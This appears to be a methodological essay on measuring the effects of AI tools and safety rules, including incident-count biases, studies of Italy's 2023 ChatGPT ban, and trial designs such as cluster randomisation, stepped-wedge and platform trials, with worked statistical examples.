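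Even with complete records from the company, researchers could not tell how many teenagers had stopped using chatbots. For example, of 100 teenagers who used the chatbot before the ban, 30 might then pose as adults, 40 switch to another chatbot and 30 stop using chatbots. Recorded conversations with under-18s would fall by 100%, but the number of teenagers talking to chatbots would fall by only 30%. Adult users see the same changes to the site, but they would be an unreliable comparison group because they would now include the teenagers who pose as adults. Repeated surveys of teenagers about every chatbot they use would avoid both problems if the teenagers answered honestly.

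### What incident counts measure

Databases of AI incidents cover many companies, so they could in principle capture harm that moves from one service to another. But the number of entries depends on what people report and how editors or software group the reports.

The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries on the Grok affair. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers about 3 million images. *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) is based on the test by nine Reuters reporters. Counting entries would give that test the same weight as the 3 million images. The second entry also results from press attention, since the reporters went looking for failures after the company announced its restrictions.

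Incidents per user are a better measure than incidents alone, but they don't solve the problem of reporting. In this invented example, a safety rule takes effect between the two years:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harmful events per million users | 50 | 30 |
| Harmful events | 500 | 600 |
| Share that somebody reports | 10% | 25% |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 150 |
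| Reported incidents per million users | 5 | 7.5 |

Reported incidents triple, although each user's risk has fallen by 40%. Dividing by the number of users removes the effect of the chatbot's growth, but reported incidents per million users still rise by half, because people now report more of the harm. Greater press interest or a new legal duty on companies to report could cause the increase in reporting. A researcher could correct for it with an independent estimate of how much harm went unreported in each year. Counting only the most serious incidents, which people would probably have reported in either year, reduces the problem but leaves fewer cases to analyse.

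The choice of denominator can also change the result. If the same people start using a chatbot for three hours a day instead of one, incidents per user may rise while incidents per hour stay the same. A rate with any denominator doesn't show whether total harm has fallen. In the example, 100 more harmful events occur after the rule, even though the chatbot has become safer for each user.

Reporting can also hide displacement. Journalists watch famous chatbots more closely than obscure ones, so if harmful use moves from a famous chatbot to an obscure one, the database may record fewer incidents while the amount of harm stays the same.

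### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the start of April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned at the end of the month. This gave researchers the reverse of an uplift study, because a whole country lost access to an AI tool while its neighbours kept it. The decision to block ChatGPT did not depend on how productive Italian programmers had recently been, so regression to the mean is much less of a worry than with Grok.

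*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT to four weeks after it. The study matched Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones who had similar profiles and earlier activity. During the ban, Italians' output (new projects, commits and pull requests) fell by 6.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 10%). The groups' trends had not differed significantly beforehand, and Italian output returned to about its earlier level after the ban. A slow trend that differed between the countries would not normally reverse in this way.

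Italians could evade the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The treated group, which was supposed to have no ChatGPT, therefore included people who still had it. This shrinks the measured effect, just as contamination of a control group does. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) examined Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The number of Italians connecting to Tor through bridges, which are entry points that are harder to block, had risen significantly by the first working day after the ban.

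Bonabi and colleagues could not see which developers used a VPN, so they repeated the analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have had time to get one. Output fell by 8.7% in that week. They consider this close enough to 6.4% to conclude that evasion had little influence on their results. But growing evasion would also produce a larger effect at the start. If nobody evaded the ban in the first week and the true effect stayed the same, the dilution formula implies that, on average, about a quarter of the developers had ChatGPT during the four weeks.

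The data are too noisy to confirm that figure. The confidence interval for the first week runs from about 3% to 14%. The weekly estimates are falls of 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, whereas they would shrink steadily if evasion kept growing. The Tor figures also suggest that some people evaded the ban almost at once, which would contaminate even the first week's estimate. Some of the output lost that week may also reflect time that developers spent finding a way round the ban, which does not measure how useful ChatGPT was.

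Developers could also replace ChatGPT with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. They saw no meaningful difference between the two groups, though these estimates are also too imprecise to rule out some switching to Copilot.

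Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban by comparing more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before it and the four after. They found no significant overall effect on the probability that a developer produced anything on a given day. For less experienced users, that probability rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23%, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' output fell by 15.2%.

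Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest reading their results as a lower bound because people evaded the ban. This is reasonable for the size of an effect but not for its direction, since evasion can shrink a measured loss towards zero but can't turn it into a gain. Evasion therefore doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about novices. Easter, which fell soon after the ban began, doesn't seem to have produced the gain either. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern when they tested two false start dates for the ban, one a week earlier and one before Easter in 2022.

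Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. However, Bonabi and colleagues' own analysis of the first week covers the same four days and still shows a fall of 8.7%. The choice of measure doesn't readily explain the disagreement either. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each developer did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer was active on a given day, but Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they used amounts. Their findings also held when they left out each comparison country in turn. Bonabi and colleagues classed the newest quarter of accounts as inexperienced and Kreitmeir and Raschky classed roughly the newer half, but it is not clear why that would turn a loss into a gain. Any effect of the ban on overall output was probably modest, and the evidence does not settle whether beginners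 gained or lost.

Unrelated events are less likely to affect results over a short period. For this reason, *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) uses the seven days before and after events that changed the cost or quality of language models, rather than 10 or 14 days. It compares unverified reviews with verified ones. A seven-day comparison misses any effect that takes weeks to develop. The comparison group can also be contaminated, since people can use AI to write verified reviews too.

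In another study of the Italian ban, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues checked whether financial analysts had stopped using AI by looking for AI-generated text in their work. They found that AI use by Italian analysts fell when the ban began, and that these analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Because both groups covered the same companies, company news is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers can also use the measured fall in AI use to correct for evasion of the ban, as they would correct for contamination in a trial.

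## Designs that guard against the distortions

Researchers who plan a study before an AI tool or safety measure arrives can guard against distortions in ways that those who studied Italy's ban afterwards could not. Each design has a drawback, usually that it needs more participants, takes longer or is less realistic, and some designs protect against one distortion while making another worse.

### What practitioners recommend

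In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, the latest version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report how people who run uplift studies deal with these problems. They invited 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

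Paskov and colleagues sort the problems into nine groups and rate how specific each is to language models. They give the highest rating only to the problem that the model can change during the study. They judge that spillover and contamination are familiar from other trials, but that the usual remedies are inadequate here. Regression to the mean is not among the nine, probably because almost all the studies were randomised trials, where it largely cancels out.

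One interviewee's team noticed that the model they were using had started to refuse more requests, and could no longer use the earlier version. An update that reaches the whole AI group at once leaves the comparison with the control group fair, as in the Active Site trial. But if some participants get it weeks before others, people in the same group receive different treatments.

The interviewees suggest that the provider keep one version of the model available until the study ends, or give researchers access to saved versions. Both options depend on the provider's cooperation, and the results may describe a model that nobody uses any more. The Center for Global Development notes that a trial can take two years or longer, and the model it tested may no longer exist as a product by then.

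To prevent leaks, the interviewees suggest restricted laptops, network blocks, monitoring of the control group and staggered schedules that keep the two groups from meeting. They also suggest an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues used network blocks and separate rooms, and surveyed participants at the end. Several interviewees would rather reward people for following the rules than rely on catching those who don't. Paying for good results is riskier, because it gives the control group a reason to cheat.

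Removing participants who break the rules, as the interviewees proposed, can introduce new errors because those people may differ from the rest. Suppose that 20% of controls would succeed without AI. The rate would be 32% among the quarter who secretly use a chatbot and 16% among the others. If the researchers remove the rule-breakers, the control group's success rate is 16%, and a 40% success rate in the AI group looks like a gain of 24 points instead of 20. An amnesty is more useful for measuring contamination, so that researchers can correct for it while keeping everyone in the analysis.

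If schedules are staggered so that the control group comes in June and the AI group in August, the groups never meet, but any trend over the summer affects the comparison. A study can avoid this by scheduling both groups in the same weeks, one in the mornings and the other in the afternoons, and sometimes swapping their slots.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists all three distortions among the threats to a trial. Its example of regression to the mean is a study that recruits low-performing employees and finds that AI "improves" their work. The paper offers 33 guidelines but says that nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better. Similarly, the interviews are good evidence of what experienced researchers worry about, but they don't show how much contamination an amnesty or a restricted laptop prevents.

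### Randomising whole groups

If colleagues share advice and templates, a researcher can randomly assign whole offices, rather than individuals, to have an AI assistant. In this design, called cluster randomisation, people share mostly with others in the same trial group. It works as long as little advice passes between offices.

The drawback is that people in the same office tend to get similar results, because they share managers, customers and habits. An extra colleague therefore adds less information than a stranger would. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in results that lies between offices. With m people per office, the number of participants needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

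design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 20 people per office and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the trial needs nearly twice as many people. Contamination also increases the sample needed, by a factor of 1/(1 − c)², which reaches 1.95 when about 28% of controls get the full effect. Below that level, a trial that randomises individuals needs fewer people, even though the effect it has to detect is smaller. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the groups and how similar their members are:

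| People per group | ICC 0.01 | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| 20 | 8% | 28% | 41% |
| 100 | 29% | 59% | 70% |

These thresholds concern only the chance of detecting an effect. Contamination also biases the estimate, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. In a study of dangerous skills, an underestimate gives false reassurance, so there may be good reason to randomise groups even if contamination is well below the threshold.

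Recruiting more people from the same offices soon adds little information. With an ICC of 0.05, an office of 20 provides as much information as about 10 unrelated people, and an office of 100 as much as about 17. No office can provide more than 20 unrelated people would (1 divided by the ICC), so ten offices can never provide more than 200 would. With so few offices, chance can also put most of the good ones in the same arm. Pairing similar offices and randomising within each pair makes this less likely.

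The analysis has to account for the clusters too. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that treating teammates as independent makes results look more precise than they are. With a design effect of 1.95, ignoring the offices would raise a test's false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 16%.

### Varying the share of people with AI

Cluster randomisation keeps spillover out of the comparison but doesn't measure it. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) described a design that does, called two-stage randomisation. The researcher first randomly decides what share of each office's staff will get the assistant, then randomly chooses which people they will be. These results are invented:

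| Share of staff with the assistant | Average score without it | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | – |
| 30% | 52 | 61 |
| 70% | 56 | 63 |

In the 70% offices, people with the assistant score 7 points more than their colleagues without it. Those colleagues score 6 points more than people in offices where nobody has it, so the total benefit of having the assistant is 13 points. The average for all staff in the 70% offices is 60.9, which is 10.9 points higher than in offices without the assistant. An ordinary trial that randomised individuals within a 70% office would measure only the 7-point difference.

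The design assumes that spillover stays within each office, and it needs more offices. With three shares instead of two, each share gets a third of the offices rather than half, so comparing any two shares as precisely as before takes 1.5 times as many offices.

Displacement is harder to contain, because users who meet a filter on one chatbot can switch to a rival outside the study. A company could switch the filter on in randomly chosen countries, but it would have to measure harm on every chatbot people use there.

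### Estimating the effect on people who comply

The earlier correction for contamination, dividing by 1 − c, assumes that everyone in the AI group uses the AI. When some don't, researchers can still estimate the effect on compliers, the people who would follow either assignment:

effect on compliers = difference in average outcomes between the groups ÷ difference in the share of people using AI

In the earlier example with 80% use in one group and 25% in the other, dividing the measured 11 points by 0.55, the difference in use, gives 20 points. The uncertainty grows by the same factor, so a confidence interval of 5 to 17 points becomes 9 to 31. The correction removes the dilution, but an interval that included zero before the correction will still include it afterward.

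The correction for non-compliance assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the trial assigns, and that assignment affects results only through the person's own use of AI. Shared templates violate the second assumption, because a control who works from templates a colleague made with the assistant benefits from it but counts as a non-user. The correction therefore does not remove all of the dilution of the measured effect.

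*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the effect on compliers as a check. Its example of compliance is using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. A strict threshold can make the estimated effect on compliers too high. Suppose that 60% of the AI group pass it and gain 20 points, another 20% use the tool less and gain 10, and nobody else uses it. The difference between the groups is 14 points. Dividing by 0.6, the share who pass the threshold, gives 23, which is more than anybody gained. Dividing by 0.8, the share who used the tool at all, gives 17.5, the correct average for users. The paper also recommends recording partial use, which would reveal the problem.

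### Comparing changes over time

A developer that changes a safety rule for all its users at once has no control group, so researchers need another way to remove the trend. One is difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the measure. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, but the check is weak when the data are noisy. In the earlier example, the slopes of the two chatbots' trends differed by 0.3 points a month. If the standard error of that difference is 0.25 points a month, a test at the 5% level would miss it nearly four times in five.

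Reporting the largest false benefit consistent with the data is more informative. With that standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in slopes extends about 0.5 points a month either side of the estimate, or about 3 points over six months. An estimated effect of 2 points would then be weak evidence of a real benefit, even if the earlier trends looked parallel.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements instead of two. The researcher fits a line to the months before the measure and allows both its level and its slope to change when the measure starts:

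outcome in month t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + noise

Here T is the month in which the measure starts, and D is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. The slope before the measure is β₁, the immediate jump is β₂ and the change in slope is β₃. The effect k months after the start is β₂ + β₃k. If a filter lowers the share of harmful answers by 1.8 points at once and makes it fall by an extra 0.2 points a month, the effect after six months is a reduction of 3 points.

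The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, and establishing that trend takes a long series. Suppose the monthly figures scatter independently around the line with a standard deviation of 1 point. With six months of earlier data, the line's prediction for six months after the filter starts has a standard error of about 2.1 points, too large to establish a 3-point effect. With 24 months, the standard error is about 0.6 points. But two years of data on a chatbot usually cover several models, and a straight line through all of them may be a poor guide to what the latest model would have done without the filter.

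Anything else that happens in the month a measure starts can also look like an effect of the measure. A comparison series helps if it comes from a place or group that had the same events but not the measure, like the neighbouring states that Glass compared with Connecticut. The researcher fits the same equation to both series and subtracts the comparison's jump and change in slope from those in the series with the measure.

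### Introducing a tool in random order

A company that cannot give everybody a new tool at once can decide at random who gets it first. In a stepped-wedge trial of four teams, one more team starts each month:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Team B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Team C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
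| Team D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

The design ties treatment to calendar time. The results with AI come two months later on average than those without it, so the usual analysis estimates a separate level for each team and each month:

outcome = team's usual level + month's level + effect of AI, if the team has it + noise

This removes the trend if all the teams share it. It also assumes that the effect is the same however long a team has had the tool. Suppose the tool adds 2 points in a team's first month and 4 in its second, and there is no other trend. Between months 2 and 3, team B starts using the tool and gains 2 points, but team A also gains 2 points because it's getting better at using the tool. Comparing their gains wrongly suggests that the tool did nothing for team B. Comparing team B with team D, which is still waiting, gives the correct answer. By month 5 no team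 is waiting, so if people are expected to get better at using the tool, a trial should keep at least one team without it until the end.

One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased roll-outs an underused and fairly cheap source of evidence, because companies often introduce products in stages anyway. The comparison works if the order of the roll-out depends on something unrelated to the outcome, such as server capacity in different regions. If the company starts with the team that had the worst month, regression to the mean will exaggerate the tool's benefit. Teams that know they're next may also start using a public chatbot while they wait.

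### A continuous trial of new models

In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. He suggests that if policymakers needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models appear.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti writes that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is easy once the participants are there. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle, since the trial took four people's dedicated work for more than a year. His plan for twice-yearly trials assumes that companies can tighten safeguards after release if a trial reveals a danger, which they can't do if outsiders have already downloaded the model.

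Adding a model partway through a trial complicates the analysis more than the organisation. Medical researchers use the term "platform trial" for a trial that adds and drops treatments as it runs. When a new treatment joins, reusing results from earlier controls would mean recruiting fewer new ones. But those earlier participants could not have been assigned to the new treatment. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) warns that this lack of randomisation over time can bias the estimate of the treatment's effect.

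Suppose a trial compares model A with no AI in spring, and model B joins in autumn. These are the average scores on a test:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 46 |
| Model A | 50 | 56 |
| Model B | – | 60 |

Model B adds 14 points compared with the autumn controls. If the researchers pool equal numbers of spring and autumn controls, the control average is 43, and model B appears to add 17.

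Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, studied an adjustment that uses the older treatment to measure the trend. Applied to this example, it estimates the autumn control score as:

(1 − ρ) × autumn controls + ρ × (spring controls + change in model A's group)

Model A's group improved by 6 points from spring to autumn, so the formula raises the spring controls' score from 40 to 46 before including them, and model B's estimated effect is again 14. The weight ρ depends on the sizes of the groups. If the no-AI and model A groups are the same size in both seasons, ρ is a quarter and the variance of the estimated control score falls by 25%. The variance of model B's estimated effect falls by only 12.5% if model B's group is as large as the autumn control group.

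To get this modest gain, the researchers have to assume that the trend is the same in both older groups. If model A's group had improved by only 2 points, they would use the formula to adjust the spring controls' score to 42, estimate the autumn control score at 45 and put model B's effect at 15, which is 1 point too high. In some of the simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues, where the older treatment was harmful and the trends differed, a test designed to have a false positive rate of 2.5% had a rate above 10%.

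Trends in uplift studies could easily differ between the groups. If people get better at using chatbots, the group with model A will improve more than the controls. If free chatbots improve, controls who break the rules by using them will gain more than people who already have model A. For outcomes such as success or failure, the standard adjustment also requires the odds to change by the same factor in each group. Equal gains in percentage points don't guarantee this, because a rise from 20% to 30% multiplies the odds of success by 1.7, while a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies them by 1.5.

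Model A must also stay in the trial unchanged, because the formula would count the effect of any update as part of the trend. Keeping people on an outdated model is expensive, but it allows a direct comparison of the two models in the same season. In the example, model B scores 4 points more than model A. METR's two developer experiments could not provide such a comparison.

Researchers may want to drop model A halfway through if it seems useless. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) shows that this decision can bias the later estimate for model B. Regression to the mean helps explain why. If model A stays because its spring group was lucky, its autumn group will probably do less well. The trend then looks smaller than it is, and model B's effect looks larger. The paper proposes an estimator that substantially reduces the bias.

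*Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) describes other methods that rely less on earlier controls the more those controls differ from current ones. Using only concurrent controls for the main result avoids all these assumptions but requires more participants. That seems better when the result will influence whether a company releases a model.

### Measuring more than once

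Many studies of weak performers or failing prompts have no control group to cancel out regression to the mean. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring everyone several times before choosing whom to study. If one test has reliability r, the average of k tests has reliability:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Choosing students by their average on several tests reduces regression to the mean, because the average is more reliable than a single score. If one test has a reliability of 0.6, the average of two has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of four 0.86. In the earlier example, students chosen because one test put them in the bottom fifth gained 5.6 points without any help. Choosing the bottom fifth on the average of two tests reduces this false gain to 3.1 points, and using four tests reduces it to 1.7. More tests would reduce it further, but they take time, and students may improve just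 by practising them.

Another solution is to select people on one measurement and use a second as the baseline. In the same example, the researcher would measure the students' progress from 41.6 instead of 36, and regression would no longer contribute to the gain. Researchers can do the same with a model by rerunning it unchanged on the prompts it failed and using the new score as the baseline.

The researcher must not use the second measurement to select students again. If the researcher drops students who did better on it, some of those who remain will have been unlucky twice, and their scores will rise again. The two tests also have to be far enough apart for temporary problems to pass, because a student who was ill for both will appear to improve on the third.

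In a randomised trial, adjusting for a baseline score also makes the result more precise. The analysis of covariance fits:

final score = a + b × baseline score + effect of AI, if assigned + noise

Adjusting final scores for baseline scores reduces the variance of the estimated effect by 36% when the correlation between the two is 0.6, so the trial needs only about 64% as many people. Comparing gains from baseline would reduce it by 20%. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting the baseline before random assignment, because people who already know their group may try harder or give up.

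Without random assignment, the same adjustment can create a false effect. In the earlier example of platforms matched on their safety scores, it would produce the same 4-point error as matching, because it also relies on the assumption that every platform with a low score will recover towards a common average.

### Borrowing from road safety

Road safety engineers face Ribicoff's problem whenever they rebuild the junctions with the most crashes. Their empirical Bayes method estimates how many crashes a junction would have had anyway by combining its own count with the average for similar junctions. An AI company could use it after adding safeguards to the topics that drew the most harmful answers:

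expected count = w × average for similar topics + (1 − w) × the topic's own count

w = μ ÷ (μ + V)

Here μ is the average count, and V is the variance of the topics' long-run rates. Suppose similar topics average 10 harmful answers a month and their counts have a variance of 20. Random variation in counts of rare events has a variance roughly equal to the average, so it accounts for 10 of the 20. The remaining 10 reflects lasting differences between topics, so V is 10 and w is 0.5.

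If the worst topic had 30 harmful answers last month, the company should expect about 20 next month without any safeguard. If the count after the safeguard is 15, it is 50% lower than last month's count but only 25% lower than the expected count. The company can also allow for a trend. If harmful answers on similar topics without the safeguard fell by 10%, the expected count becomes 18, and the safeguard's estimated effect is a fall of 17%.

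This is the earlier formula for test scores in another form, with 1 − w as the reliability. It lets the company estimate the reliability from a single period if it has counts for many similar topics. With only five or six topics, the estimate of V would be very uncertain.

The result also depends on which topics count as similar. If the topic is about suicide and the others are about copyright, their average is little help in estimating its true rate. If that rate is 30 a month, the safeguard has prevented 15 harmful answers, but the method gives an estimate of only 5.

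### How the protections conflict

Isolating participants, as in the Active Site trial, prevents contamination of the control group but also deprives the AI group of help that real users have. Fixing the model's version defines the treatment clearly but makes the results outdated sooner. METR's possible redesign would lead developers to withhold fewer tasks but might lead more of them to refuse to take part.

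Statistical safeguards can also require far more people than most studies recruit. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and treating a new claim as established only if its P value is below 0.005. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, an individually randomised trial needs about 200 people at the usual threshold of 0.05 and about 330 at 0.005. Randomising offices of 20 people with an ICC of 0.05 raises the larger figure to about 650, nearly six times the median study size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews. A good baseline test could reduce this to about 420 if it predicts differences between offices as well as those between colleagues.

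Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. A closed trial and an open one will often produce different results because they measure different things. If a closed trial finds a 20-point uplift and a workplace trial finds 12, the workplace may have made AI less useful, or its control group may have used AI too. Records of AI use can help distinguish these explanations. If 85% of the workplace AI group and 25% of its control group used AI, the difference in use is 60 points, and dilution alone would reduce the uplift from 20 points to 12.
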